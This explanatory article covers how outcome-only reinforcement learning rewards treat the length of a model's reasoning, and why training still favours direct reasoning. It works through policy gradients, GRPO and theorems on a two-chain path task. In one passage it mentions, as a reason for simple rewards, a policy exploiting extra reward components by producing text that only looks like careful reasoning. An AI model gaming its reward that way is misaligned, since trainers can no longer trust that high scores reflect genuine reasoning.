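# Outcome-only reward and inefficient reasoning: why a reward that ignores length does not fix which reasoning algorithm a model learns

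## How language models are trained on final answers alone

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Companies train such models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. This score is called the reward. For problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming problems, the simplest reward depends only on the final answer. A direct solution then gets the same reward as one that reaches the same answer after thousands of unnecessary steps, although the longer solution uses far more computing time. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that on a simple path-following task, a small model can come arbitrarily close to the maximum reward with either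 kind of solution.

### Tokens, trajectories and policies

A language model works on tokens, which are the words, word fragments, digits and symbols that software splits text into. Given a starting text, called the prompt, such as "What is 17 × 6?", the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which can have more than 100,000 entries. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. This repeats until the model produces a special end token or the text reaches a maximum length. One run might produce "10 × 6 = 60. 7 × 6 = 42. 60 + 42 = 102. Answer: 102."

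That whole generated sequence, including the answer, is a trajectory (many papers write "rollout"). The written working before the answer is the chain of thought. The policy is the model itself, seen as a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token. After "60 + 42 =" the policy might put 0.98 on "102" and spread the remaining 0.02 over all other tokens. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, match these terms to the general vocabulary of reinforcement learning. They also point out that a robot's action can have uncertain results, whereas appending a given token always produces the same longer text, so all the randomness in generation comes from the policy.

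Because the model samples each trajectory at random, the same prompt can produce a different one on the next run. To multiply 17 by 6, the model might add up six 17s, lose count, start over, check the total by subtracting 18 from 120, repeat the check, and only then write 102. Suppose this trajectory takes 900 tokens and a direct one takes 30, and both end in the right answer.

### The reward and the objective

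An outcome-only reward depends only on a trajectory's final answer. It is usually 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. A 30-token trajectory and a 900-token trajectory that reach the right answer both get 1, while a trajectory with a faultless method and a slip in the last line gets 0. A process reward scores intermediate steps, with or without the final answer, so a person or a second model has to judge whether each step is sound.

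Checking only the answer takes little computation. For a mathematics problem, a short program compares the model's result with a stored one, and for a programming problem, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. To simplify checking, *DAPO* (2025), which describes an openly released training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, used a language model to rewrite problems so that every answer would be an integer. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the answer to the rewritten problem is a + b + c. An outcome-only reward is also comparatively hard to exploit. Yang and colleagues argue that each extra component in a reward gives the policy something else to exploit, for instance by producing text that only looks like careful reasoning.

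Training aims to maximise the expected reward, which in symbols is

J(θ) = E[ r(τ) ]

Here τ is a trajectory, r(τ) is its reward, and θ is the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its policy. E is the average over prompts from the training set and the trajectories the policy generates for them. When the reward is 1 or 0, this average is the success rate, which is how *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's accuracy. A policy that answers 80% of the prompts correctly has J = 0.8, whether it typically uses 30 tokens per prompt or 900.

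### Policy gradient

The checker returns a bare number, with no hint of how the parameters should change to improve it. Policy gradient methods get round this by working on the probabilities of tokens. They generate trajectories with the current policy, score them, and then adjust the parameters so that tokens from better-rewarded trajectories become more probable. The classic version is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced long before language models of this kind existed. In present-day notation it reads

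∇J(θ) = E[ (r(τ) − b) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which to move the parameters so that a quantity rises fastest. At step t the policy π has chosen token aₜ after the text sₜ, and ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction that makes this choice more probable. The bracket in front multiplies this direction, so the update makes the trajectory's tokens more probable if the bracket is positive and less probable if it is negative.

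The formula comes from differentiating J, which is the sum over all possible trajectories of each one's probability times its reward. Only the probability depends on the parameters. The identity ∇p = p · ∇ log p turns the gradient of the sum into an average over trajectories, which can be estimated by sampling. The Σ appears because the logarithm of a trajectory's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its token probabilities. The baseline b is typically an estimate of the average reward. Subtracting it makes the gradient estimate less noisy and, as long as b does not depend on the tokens in question, leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

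With a single reward at the end, the same multiplier applies to every token in the trajectory, as it already did in Williams's version for delayed rewards. When the 900-token trajectory reaches 102, the update reinforces the miscount and the repeated check along with the addition that produced the answer.

Williams also treats the simplest possible learner, one that makes a single choice between two options, and it serves well for a calculation by hand. Let p be the probability of taking the direct method for 17 × 6, and 1 − p that of taking the roundabout one. After each attempt the rule changes p by

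ρ · r · (y − p)

where ρ is a step size, r the reward, and y is 1 after a direct attempt and 0 after a roundabout one. Start with p = 0.3 and ρ = 0.1. If the roundabout method always failed, only direct attempts would change anything, and p would climb to 0.37, then to 0.433, and on towards 1. Now let both methods always succeed. Each direct attempt raises p by 0.07 and each roundabout attempt lowers it by 0.03, but the roundabout attempts come up more often, and on average the two movements cancel exactly (0.3 × 0.07 = 0.7 × 0.03). The expected reward is 1 whatever the value of p, so there is no slope to climb.

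Individual attempts still push p up and down, and over a long run it drifts towards 0 or 1. Because the two methods earn the same reward, which end it reaches depends on chance and its starting value. A language model is much more complicated. One set of parameters governs all its token choices, so an update from one prompt also changes the model's behavior on others.

### Comparing answers within a group

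Much of the training on checkable answers uses a variant called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to supply the baseline. GRPO does without that network. It generates a group of answers to the same prompt and compares them with one another. Each answer receives an advantage:

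advantage = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The advantage replaces the multiplier (r − b) in the REINFORCE formula and is the same for every token in an answer. Here is a group of four answers to the prompt above, two right and two wrong, with a mean reward of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Final answer | Length in tokens | Reward | Advantage |
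|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 30 | 1 | +1 |
| 102 | 900 | 1 | +1 |
| 96 | 25 | 0 | −1 |
| 112 | 700 | 0 | −1 |

The update makes the tokens of both right answers more probable and those of both wrong answers less probable. The calculation does not use the answers' lengths. Some systems, including *DAPO*, score a wrong answer as −1 instead of 0, but normalisation yields the same four advantages.

Suppose next that all four answers are right, at lengths of 30, 60, 900 and 4,000 tokens. Every reward is 1, so every reward equals the mean and its difference from the mean is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations commonly add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. All four advantages are then zero, and the group contributes nothing to the policy gradient. If the model always answers a prompt correctly but takes unnecessary steps, the reward on that prompt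 therefore does not train it to remove them.

Four wrong answers cancel in the same way, so the model learns nothing from prompts far beyond its ability. In the *DAPO* experiments, the number of prompts with only right answers kept growing during training, so the system now discards all-right and all-wrong groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) builds on this filter and gives extra weight to the rare right answers on hard prompts.

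Length can still affect training through the update rule, which can be changed without changing the reward. In the *DeepSeekMath* version of GRPO, the update averages over the tokens within each answer, so a token in the 900-token answer has one thirtieth the weight of a token in the 30-token answer. *DAPO* weights all tokens equally instead. Many versions also penalize the model for drifting too far from a reference copy, and this penalty still applies when every advantage is zero.

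### The discount factor

Reinforcement learning has a standard device for making delay costly. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward is multiplied for every step it is delayed. When a trajectory of T tokens earns a single reward r on its last token, the discounted reward, counted from the first token, is

γ^(T−1) · r

With a per-token discount factor of γ = 0.999, a correct 30-token answer is worth about 0.97 and a correct 900-token answer about 0.41. With γ = 1, both are worth exactly 1.

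Training on checkable answers usually sets the discount factor γ to 1. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all training frameworks for language models do so and that other values have received little study. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) uses the typical setup, with a reward of 0 or 1 for the whole response and no discounting. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes this practice to the goal of improving complete responses rather than individual tokens.

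### DeepSeek-R1 and the open question

The best-known case of this kind of training is DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, which was trained with GRPO and had no worked solutions to imitate. Its reward gave equal weight to answering correctly and to putting the reasoning between the required tags. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew longer. R1 itself went through further stages, with added rewards for keeping to one language and for matching human preferences.

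The tag requirement means that R1-Zero's reward was not strictly outcome-only, but neither part of the reward measured the quality or length of the reasoning. A reasoning algorithm is the step-by-step procedure that a model carries out in the tokens it generates. For example, a model might split 17 into 10 and 7, or it might add, lose count and start over. If both procedures give right answers, the reward does not determine which one the model learns.

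## What a reward that ignores length can and cannot rank

An outcome-only reward takes no account of length, which may seem to imply that training with it cannot favor a short method over a long one. The argument for that conclusion goes like this:

1. The reward depends only on the final answer.
2. Policies with trajectories of very different lengths can give almost the same answers.
3. Therefore the objective, which is the expected reward, does not rank policies by length.
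4. Training does nothing but maximise the objective.
5. Therefore training cannot favor short methods over long ones.

Statement 1 defines an outcome-only reward. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove statement 2 for a simple task, and statement 3 follows if worded carefully. Statement 4 is false, because training does more than maximise the objective. Without statement 4, the argument applies only to the reward and does not support the conclusion about training.

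### Long trajectories with almost the maximum reward

In this task, the two-chain task, the prompt describes two separate chains of n vertices each (points joined in a row by links called edges) and names a starting vertex on one of them. The model writes one vertex after another until it writes the last vertex of either chain, which is its answer. It can write any vertex next, including one on the other chain. It receives the reward if its answer is the end of its starting chain. In a direct traversal, the model only steps forward, one vertex at a time. In a random walk, it steps forward or backward by chance. Both can earn the reward, even if the random walk mostly steps backward.

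The result about long trajectories is as follows. Choose any ε > 0 and δ > 0, however small, and any number of steps k, however large. Then for any chain length n of at least 3 and any mix of starting vertices, some setting of the model's parameters has both of these properties:

- its expected reward is above 1 − ε;
- on every prompt, its trajectory is longer than k steps with probability above 1 − δ.

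If ε = δ = 0.001 and k = 1,000,000, there is a model that answers correctly more than 99.9% of the time and, on every prompt, has a greater than 99.9% chance of taking more than a million steps to answer.

Such models nearly maximise the reward, but they do not tie exactly with the direct method. The network converts its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which never gives any token a probability of exactly zero. Every version of the model, including one that almost always goes straight forward, therefore has some chance of straying onto the wrong chain, so its expected reward is always slightly below 1.

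The objective can therefore rank two particular models by their rewards, but either the direct or the wandering model can rank higher. Suppose a direct model has an expected reward of 0.9999. Setting ε to 0.00005 in the result above gives a model that wanders for a million steps and has a higher expected reward. A still more reliable direct model ranks above that one, and so on without end. The objective ranks these models by reliability. The precise version of statement 3 is that no reward threshold below 1 rules out long trajectories.

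### When every move is equally good

Policy gradient training responds to differences in expected reward, so it matters how much a backward step lowers that reward. A backward step would not lower it at all if the walker could never leave the right chain. Suppose such a walker steps forward with probability p and backward with probability 1 − p, except at the first vertex, where it can only go forward. If p is above zero, the walker is certain to reach the right end eventually, from any vertex.

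From the third vertex of a five-vertex chain, this walker succeeds with probability 1 whether it steps forward or backward. Its expected reward is therefore p · 1 + (1 − p) · 1 = 1 for every p above zero, so the slope with respect to p is zero. A walker with p = 0.1 needs 1,840 steps on average from the first vertex, but the reward gives it no push towards the four-step direct route.

Ran-Milo and colleagues derive the general form of this slope. They ask how the probability of some event changes when the model's score for the forward move rises a little. The answer is an average over walks of a sum with one term for each vertex x along the way:

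(probability of moving forward from x) × (u(next vertex) − u(x))

Here u(x) is the probability of the event for a walk that starts at x. In the paper's proof, the event is a jump of two or more positions before the walk ends. The same algebra works when the event is finishing on the right chain, and the backward move has a matching expression. Every term contains a difference in u between neighboring vertices, so every term is zero where success is equally likely from all of them.

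A real model cannot be exactly in this flat case, since softmax always leaves it some chance of straying, but it can be very close. This is one reason the paper's theorems about training assume that the model starts with a substantial chance of switching chains on its first step. The authors note that without this assumption, the model might start near one of the solutions, and asking which one training selects would be vacuous.

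### Errors put a price on length

One objection to statement 2 is that real models make mistakes. If every step carries some risk of error, a trajectory of a thousand steps should fail more often than one of four steps, so a reward for right answers would indirectly penalize length.

A simplified calculation shows how large this effect is. It is not in the paper, but it relies on a symmetry that Ran-Milo and colleagues prove. Suppose that at each step the walker has a small probability η of jumping to a random vertex of either chain, and otherwise moves as before. Each vertex has a counterpart at the same distance from the end of the other chain, and a jump is equally likely to land on either. The chances of finishing correctly from a vertex and from its counterpart add up to 1, so after a jump the walker has a 1/2 chance of finishing correctly, whatever it does next.

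Let T be the number of steps the walk would take without errors. The walker avoids every jump with probability E[(1 − η)^T], in which case it is right for certain. Otherwise it is right half the time. This gives

expected reward = 1/2 + 1/2 · E[(1 − η)^T]

The table applies the formula to three walkers that start at the first vertex of a five-vertex chain.

| Error per step (η) | p = 1 (4 steps) | p = 0.5 (16 steps on average) | p = 0.1 (1,840 steps on average) |
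|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.980 | 0.929 | 0.525 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.992 | 0.676 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9998 | 0.9992 | 0.922 |
| 0.000001 | 0.999998 | 0.999992 | 0.9991 |

With one error per hundred steps, the slowest walker does barely better than guessing, so it earns much less reward than the direct walker. With one error per million steps, their rewards differ by less than 0.001, although the slowest walker still takes 460 times as many steps.

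The formula closely resembles a discounted reward. For a walker that always reaches the right answer, a discount factor γ gives an expected reward of E[γ^(T−1)]. If γ = 1 − η, the expression above increases whenever this one does, so an error rate of 0.001 ranks these walkers exactly as a discount factor of 0.999 would. When η times the length is small, each additional step lowers the expected reward by about η/2 rather than η, because a walker that has lost its way still guesses right half the time.

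A discount factor that engineers choose stays fixed, but the penalty that errors place on length shrinks as the model improves and its error rate η falls. The difference in success probability between moving forward and moving backward shrinks too. On the third vertex of the chain, with p = 0.5 and η = 0.001, the forward neighbor has a success probability of 0.9965 and the backward neighbor 0.9926, a difference of about 0.004. At η = 0.000001, the difference is about 0.000004.

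Differences this small also rarely show up in a sample. At one error per million steps, the slow walker gives a wrong answer about once in 1,100 attempts. If training compares answers in groups of 16, as GRPO might, only about one group in 70 contains a wrong answer. The other groups contain only right answers and add nothing to the policy gradient.

The calculation leaves out that, in the paper's model, a step can also slip to a nearby position on the other chain, in which case the outcome is not a coin flip. A more important limitation is that extra steps never help on this task. In a mathematics problem, some extra steps catch mistakes, and a reward for right answers then favors the longer trajectory. Ayoub and colleagues describe the effect of length on accuracy as contested. In a real reasoning model, longer reasoning could therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, or even increase it,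 depending on what the model does with the extra tokens.

### Token caps

Most training runs also penalize length through a token cap, a maximum trajectory length, because they cannot let a model generate forever. If the model reaches the cap, the software stops generation, and a trajectory without an answer usually gets no reward. Ayoub and colleagues define accuracy as the probability of a correct answer within H tokens, where H is the cap.

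Ran-Milo and colleagues' task has no cap on the number of steps. The walk continues until it reaches the end of a chain, which happens with probability 1, so near-maximising policies can take arbitrarily long walks. With a cap of H steps, a policy can have an expected reward above 1 − ε only if it finishes within H steps with probability above 1 − ε. This rules out the million-step walks unless the cap is also in the millions.

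Below the cap, however, the reward still ignores length. If the same three walkers make no errors, then under a cap of 20 steps the direct walker always finishes, the p = 0.5 walker finishes about 75% of the time, and the p = 0.1 walker finishes about 1% of the time. Under a cap of 100, the p = 0.5 walker finishes 99.96% of the time, so its average reward is almost the same as the direct walker's, even though the direct walker is four times as fast. Under a cap of 10,000, even the p = 0.1 walker finishes 99.6% of the time.

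A cap on steps therefore works differently from a steady risk of error. An extra step doesn't reduce the reward unless it takes the trajectory past the cap, in which case the whole reward is lost. The pressure to shorten reasoning depends on how often the model's trajectories come near the cap. If a model typically uses a tenth of a generous cap, it faces almost no pressure to use fewer steps, even if it could have solved the problem in a hundredth of the cap.

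### Rewarding the goal or charging for each action

In the 1990s, Sven Koenig and Reid Simmons compared two kinds of reward for an agent that has to reach a goal in an unfamiliar environment, such as a robot in a maze. The first gives the agent 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, and the second gives it −1 for every action. Koenig (1997), in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*, points out that without discounting, every successful path earns a total of 1 under the first reward, so a learner cannot tell short paths from long ones. Under the second, a path's total is minus its length, so the shortest path has the highest total.

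Their best-known results are about how long the agent searches before it first reaches the goal, which is a different question. The agent they analyze uses Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of how good each action is in each state, and it always takes the action with the highest estimate.

If all estimates start at zero and only the goal brings a reward, every estimate stays at zero until the agent first reaches the goal. The agent has no record of what it has already tried, so at best it picks actions at random. In some environments, the average search time is then at least exponential in the number of states, a result that Koenig credits to Whitehead (1991). One example is a row of n states in which every state between the first and the goal has one action that leads forward and one that leads back to the start. Solving Koenig's equations for this row gives an average of 3 · 2^(n−2)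 − 2 actions, which is 22 for five states and 786,430 for twenty.

If each action instead carries a penalty, the estimate for an action drops as soon as the agent has tried it, which steers the agent towards untried actions. *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) shows that a simple change of this kind makes the search tractable. The worst case grows in proportion to n³, provided that actions have predictable results, the agent can always still reach the goal, and there are at most n² actions in total. No method that starts without knowledge of the environment can improve on this cubic growth, because *Exploration with and without a Map* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) constructs an environment in which any such method can need (n³ − n)/6 actions.

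An agent can avoid exponentially slow learning even when the reward has no penalty for length. Koenig and Simmons (1996) stress in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that changing the initial estimates works as well. If the reward still comes only at the goal, with discounting, but all estimates start at 1 instead of 0, the cubic bound holds again. Untried actions then look better than tried ones, so the agent explores systematically. The speed of learning depends on whether the agent keeps a record of its failed attempts.

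The bounds also count the actions a learner takes before its first success. The two-chain task has only two possible answers, so a model that picks vertices at random is right half the time and receives rewards from the start. A bound on the time to the first success therefore does not show which of the many successful policies the model ends up with.

Koenig and Liu (2000), in *Representations of Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, come closer to the ranking question by asking which plan each reward makes optimal in environments with traps, such as a staircase that a robot can fall down. With a penalty per action and no discounting, the optimal plan is certain to reach the goal if any plan is, because a trapped robot never reaches the goal and its penalties never stop. With discounting, neither the penalty nor the goal-only reward guarantees this, so the optimal plan may accept some risk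 of a trap to save time. The undiscounted guarantee does not carry over to language models, where a wrong answer ends the trajectory and stops the penalties just as a right answer does.

### Why the conclusion about training does not follow

The policy that training produces can depend on the starting model and the prompts used, as well as on how the reward scores policies. Training changes the model in small steps, and each step depends on how the expected reward varies close to the current model. Even in the two-option learner from Williams's paper, when both options always succeed, the starting probability affects which one the learner settles on. The claim that training only maximises the objective leaves out these effects.

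Ran-Milo and colleagues show that the claim fails on their own task. They prove again, this time under the assumptions they use to analyze training, that slow solutions can nearly maximise the objective, so these solutions are available to the model while it learns. They then prove that if enough training prompts start near the end of a chain, policy gradient makes every step a forward step with probability arbitrarily close to 1. They call this preference implicit bias, meaning that training favours some solutions over others that do almost equally well on the objective.

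If all the training prompts start far from the end of the chain, the model's behavior barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with the chain's length. Both direct and slow policies can earn nearly the maximum reward for any mix of starting vertices, including this one. The list of such policies is the same whether training stalls or succeeds, so it cannot explain the difference.

The error calculation suggests how a preference for short methods could arise. Early in training, a model makes errors often, so a backward step lowers its expected reward by adding more chances to go wrong. The model may therefore learn to favor forward steps while they still make a difference to the reward. Near the maximum reward, extra length has almost no effect, so a model that became reliable first, while still moving back and forth, would have almost no gradient left to shorten its path.

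## Why training found the direct path, and when it fails

Implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some of several equally good solutions rather than others. It appears even in a problem with two unknowns. For example, gradient descent can adjust two numbers, w₁ and w₂, to make w₁ + 2w₂ equal 5, with the squared error as the loss. Infinitely many pairs have zero loss. Each update moves the pair along the direction (1, 2), so a run that starts at (0, 0) ends at (1, 2), while a run that starts at (4, 0) ends at (4.2, 0.4). Both end points have zero loss, and the starting point determines which one gradient descent reaches.

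Direct and wandering policies can both nearly maximise the reward on the two-chain task, so Ran-Milo and colleagues study whether policy gradient reaches a direct or a wandering one from a particular kind of starting model.

### The model and its starting point

Each prompt lists the edges of the two chains and then gives the starting vertex. The vertex labels are random in every prompt, so the model has to use the edges rather than a memorized route. The proofs about training concern a single-layer transformer with linear attention. This model gives each edge a score that depends on the current vertex, then adds that score to the totals of the two vertices the edge connects. Softmax turns these totals into probabilities for the next vertex.

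The authors assume that the starting model treats all vertices alike. Its behavior then depends on just three scores:

- α, for the edge that leads out of the current vertex;
- β, for the edge that leads into it;
- γ, for every edge that does not touch it.

A higher α makes forward steps more probable, a higher β backward steps, and a higher γ jumps to other vertices. Training changes the model's behavior only through these three scores. In the proofs, training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward in continuous time, without sampling noise, and the model can neither output edges nor stay where it is.

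Two further assumptions represent the effect of pretraining. On the model's first step, the probability of going forward exceeds the probability of going backward by more than a constant ζ, and the probability of switching to the other chain is above another constant. Because ζ does not shrink as the chains grow, the forward preference is strong compared with chance on long chains, although the authors call it weak. With 1,000 vertices per chain, the model chooses among 1,999 possible next vertices. If ζ = 0.05, the one correct vertex must have a probability above 5%, which is about 100 times its probability under a uniform random choice.

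### With and without easy examples

An easy example is a prompt that starts near the end of its chain. Theorem 2 in the paper covers training sets that contain some of these. Suppose a share c of the prompts start at most s steps from the end, where s is a fixed number, and all the others start farther away than some fixed fraction of the chain's length. Then for any ε > 0, after a training time of at most the order of

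n² / (c · ε²)

every step the model takes is a forward step with probability at least 1 − ε. This holds for any starting vertex, including ones farther from the end than any in the training set.

Doubling the length of the chains multiplies this time bound by four, and halving the share of easy examples doubles it. A 1% share is still enough, but it makes the bound 100 times as large as with easy examples alone. The guarantee applies to single steps, so a longer walk needs a smaller ε. For a walk of 19 steps to be direct with probability 95%, ε has to be about 0.0027, which makes the time bound about 340 times as large as for ε = 0.05.

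The theorem assumes that no training prompts fall between the easy and the distant ones. Ran-Milo and colleagues think this condition is an artefact of their proof, because in their experiments training also succeeds with starting vertices at every distance.

Theorem 3 covers training sets without easy examples. Suppose every prompt starts farther from the end than a fixed fraction of the chain's length. Then, at every training time below

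ε² · e^(κn)

the probability of any outcome differs by less than ε from its value before training. The outcome could be a right answer, or a walk of more than 50 steps. The positive constant κ depends on the fraction and on the starting model, but not on n. The authors give no numerical value for it. If κ were 0.1, going from 100 to 200 vertices per chain would multiply the time by about 22,000.

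Some training sets lie between the cases the two theorems cover. For example, if the easiest prompts start √n steps from the end, Theorem 3 does not apply, and Theorem 2 gives no useful bound because its hidden constants depend on s, which grows with n here.

### Why forward steps raise the reward

The proofs separate trajectories with a long jump from those without one. A long jump is a step that changes the distance to the end, on either chain, by two or more. After a long jump, the walker is equally likely to finish on either chain, thanks to the same symmetry that the error calculation in the previous section relied on. Let h be the probability of at least one long jump before the walk ends, and let S be the probability of success if there is none. Then

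success = (1 − h) · S + h · 1/2

With h = 0.4 and S = 0.95, for instance, the walker succeeds 77% of the time.

A walker that makes no long jump can leave its chain only by slipping to a nearby position on the other chain. At most three such positions are available at any moment, while a long jump has roughly 2n possible targets. On long chains, S is therefore close to 1 for a walk that starts near the end. Almost all failures involve a long jump, so training mainly has to lower h to raise the reward.

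A lower γ makes jumps less probable at every step. A higher α or a lower β makes the walk end sooner, which leaves fewer opportunities to jump. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that the risk of a long jump never decreases with distance from the end, so a forward step reduces the remaining risk and a backward step increases it. They conclude that, for prompts that start near the end of a long chain, success rises with α and falls with β and γ. Gradient flow therefore raises α and lowers the other two.

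The starting model's forward preference keeps these walks short. If a walker steps forward with probability p and backward with probability q, and p is larger, it needs at most d/(p − q) steps on average to reach an end d steps away. If p − q is 0.1, a walk from three steps away takes at most 30 steps on average. The proof uses this bound to show that the effect of long jumps outweighs all other effects. The result that risk grows with distance holds even for a walker that mostly moves backward.

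### Why distant starting points teach almost nothing

A simplified walker shows how quickly the learning signal fades with distance. Suppose it steps forward with probability f and otherwise makes a long jump. For a start d steps away, the earlier error formula becomes

success = 1/2 + f^d / 2

The slope of this expression, (d/2) · f^(d−1), measures how much a small increase in f would raise the reward.

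| Distance from the end | Slope at f = 0.5 | Slope at f = 0.9 | Slope at f = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 steps | 0.375 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 10 steps | 0.0098 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| 40 steps | 0.00000000004 | 0.33 | 9.1 |

At f = 0.5, the slope is about 14 billion times smaller for a start 40 steps away than for a start one step away. The walker still earns the reward half the time, but its rewards contain almost no information about which steps were good.

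Easy examples solve this problem because the same three scores apply all along the chain, so a model that learns to step forward near the end also steps forward far from it. In the simplified calculation, distant starts then help too. At f = 0.9, a start 10 steps away has a larger slope than a start one step away, and at f = 0.98, a start 40 steps away has the largest slope in the table. The proof of Theorem 2 does not rely on this extra help. In the proof, the model learns from the easy examples, and the distant ones contribute negligibly.

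A model that trains only on distant starts learns almost nothing, not even a slow method that works, so its answers stay close to guesses. Theorem 3 therefore concerns whether learning succeeds at all, and only Theorem 2 bears on efficiency, since it describes the route a successful model takes.

### Small models on the chain task

Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained single-layer models without the simplifications. These models learned both their attention weights and their value weights, which determine how much each edge adds to each possible output. The researchers trained them using REINFORCE on sampled trajectories. They set the initial weights randomly on the scale of 0.00000001, so at first the models gave every token about the same probability, whether or not it was a forward step.

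With training prompts that started at every distance from the end, the results were as follows.

| Vertices per chain | Right answers | Direct traversals |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 100% | 99.3% |
| 12 | 99.3% | 94.2% |

With 12 vertices, about 5% of the tests ended in a right answer by some other route, for instance one that skipped vertices.

In another run with 12 vertices, all training prompts started at most four steps from the end. The model solved every test by direct traversal, with starts up to 11 steps away. It did better than the model trained on all distances, even on prompts harder than any in its own training. This fits the theory, in which the model learns direct traversal from the easy examples.

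A third experiment used chains of five vertices and tested only the hardest prompts, which start at the first vertex. Models were more accurate when their training sets also contained easier prompts than when they trained on the hardest ones alone, even though a mismatch between training and test data usually hurts performance.

### Language models on systems of equations

Two real language models were given shuffled systems of equations in 15 variables to test whether easy examples also matter for them. Every variable is 0 or 1. Each equation takes the sum of up to two variables, sometimes with 1 added or subtracted, and sets another variable to 0 if the result is even or 1 if it is odd. The model must find the value of one target variable. A problem's difficulty is the length of the longest chain of dependencies between a known value and the target.

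The models were Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, each with about three billion parameters. Both were trained with GRPO for 800 updates, with a reward for the right answer in the required format. The test had 1,000 problems with chains of 14 dependencies.

| Training problems | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 14 dependencies only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| 1 to 14 dependencies | 96.2% | 99.3% |
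| 1 to 9 dependencies | 91.6% | 98.6% |

Because the answer is always 0 or 1, guessing gets about 50% right. On 1,000 problems, a guesser's score would typically fall within three percentage points of that, so Qwen's 52.9% after hard-only training is hardly distinguishable from chance. Models trained on problems with at most nine dependencies did almost as well as those trained on the full range, although none of their training problems were as hard as the test.

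Ran-Milo and colleagues also tested a much smaller model, with 100 million parameters, which had already trained on worked solutions to similar arithmetic problems with two to ten operations. Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue developed this setup for their 2025 study *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. After further training with GRPO on only 20-operation problems, the model solved 43% of 197 test problems with 20 operations. It solved 85% when trained instead on a mixture of 10 to 20 operations, and 79% when trained on a mixture of 10 to 17.

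These three percentages are pass@128 scores, which count a problem as solved if at least one of the model's 128 attempts is right. A model that succeeds on just 1% of its attempts at a problem would have a 72% chance of solving it by this measure. The scores show that easier problems extended the range of what the model could sometimes solve, but not how reliably it solved those problems.

The gains from mixing difficulties depend on including easier problems, not just on having more difficulty levels. The authors compared training sets with the same number of levels and the same share of problems at the hardest level. For Qwen, training on levels 5, 10 and 15 gave an accuracy of 96.8%, while levels 13, 14 and 15 gave 52.9%. For the small model, training on problems with 10, 13, 17 and 20 operations gave a pass@128 score of 80%, against 48% for 17, 18, 19 and 20.

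The theory does not fully carry over to the equations. Easy prompts alone were enough for perfect results on the chain task, but training on only very simple equations did not lead to success on the hardest ones. Ran-Milo and colleagues do not determine what mix of difficulties would be just enough.

### How easy problems make harder ones learnable

A related paper, *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), analyzes the order in which a model masters problems of different difficulty. The model has to apply a sequence of L operations to a starting state and report the final state. The part of the network that carries out a single operation is perfect from the start and does not change, so the model only has to learn which operation comes next.

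Policy gradient learns short sequences when the reward depends only on the final state. Beyond a critical length, the gradient at the start of training becomes exponentially small, much as it does for distant starts on the two-chain task. Supervised training on the intermediate steps can learn longer sequences because it gives feedback at every step.

When the training set mixes lengths, the model learns short sequences first, and these make slightly longer ones learnable. Huang and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum, since nobody schedules the problems by difficulty. How smoothly it proceeds depends on the ratio between consecutive lengths in the training set. If the ratio is moderate, the longer sequences begin to provide a useful gradient before the shorter ones stop. If it is large, progress stalls for a long time and then resumes abruptly. In Huang and colleagues' multiplication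 example, a model that trains on a full range of digit counts progresses steadily, while one that trains on a few widely separated counts goes through long periods without improvement on the larger numbers.

The simplified walker behaves similarly. If it trains only on starts one step and 40 steps from the end, the distant starts stay near chance until f is well above 0.9. If starts at 3 and 10 steps are added, at least one distance has a sizeable slope throughout training. This suggests that the wide gap in Theorem 2 is compatible with the plateaus that Huang and colleagues describe. The theorem guarantees success in polynomial time, but success on distant starts may come late and suddenly.

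Zhang, Neubig and Yue reached a related conclusion by experiment. As Huang and colleagues describe it, reinforcement learning improves reasoning most on problems just beyond what the model can already do, and training on other difficulty levels soon stops helping. Zhang, Neubig and Yue always trained on problems that were either harder or easier than the test problems. Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained on the test difficulty itself, which worked worse than training on an easier mixture.

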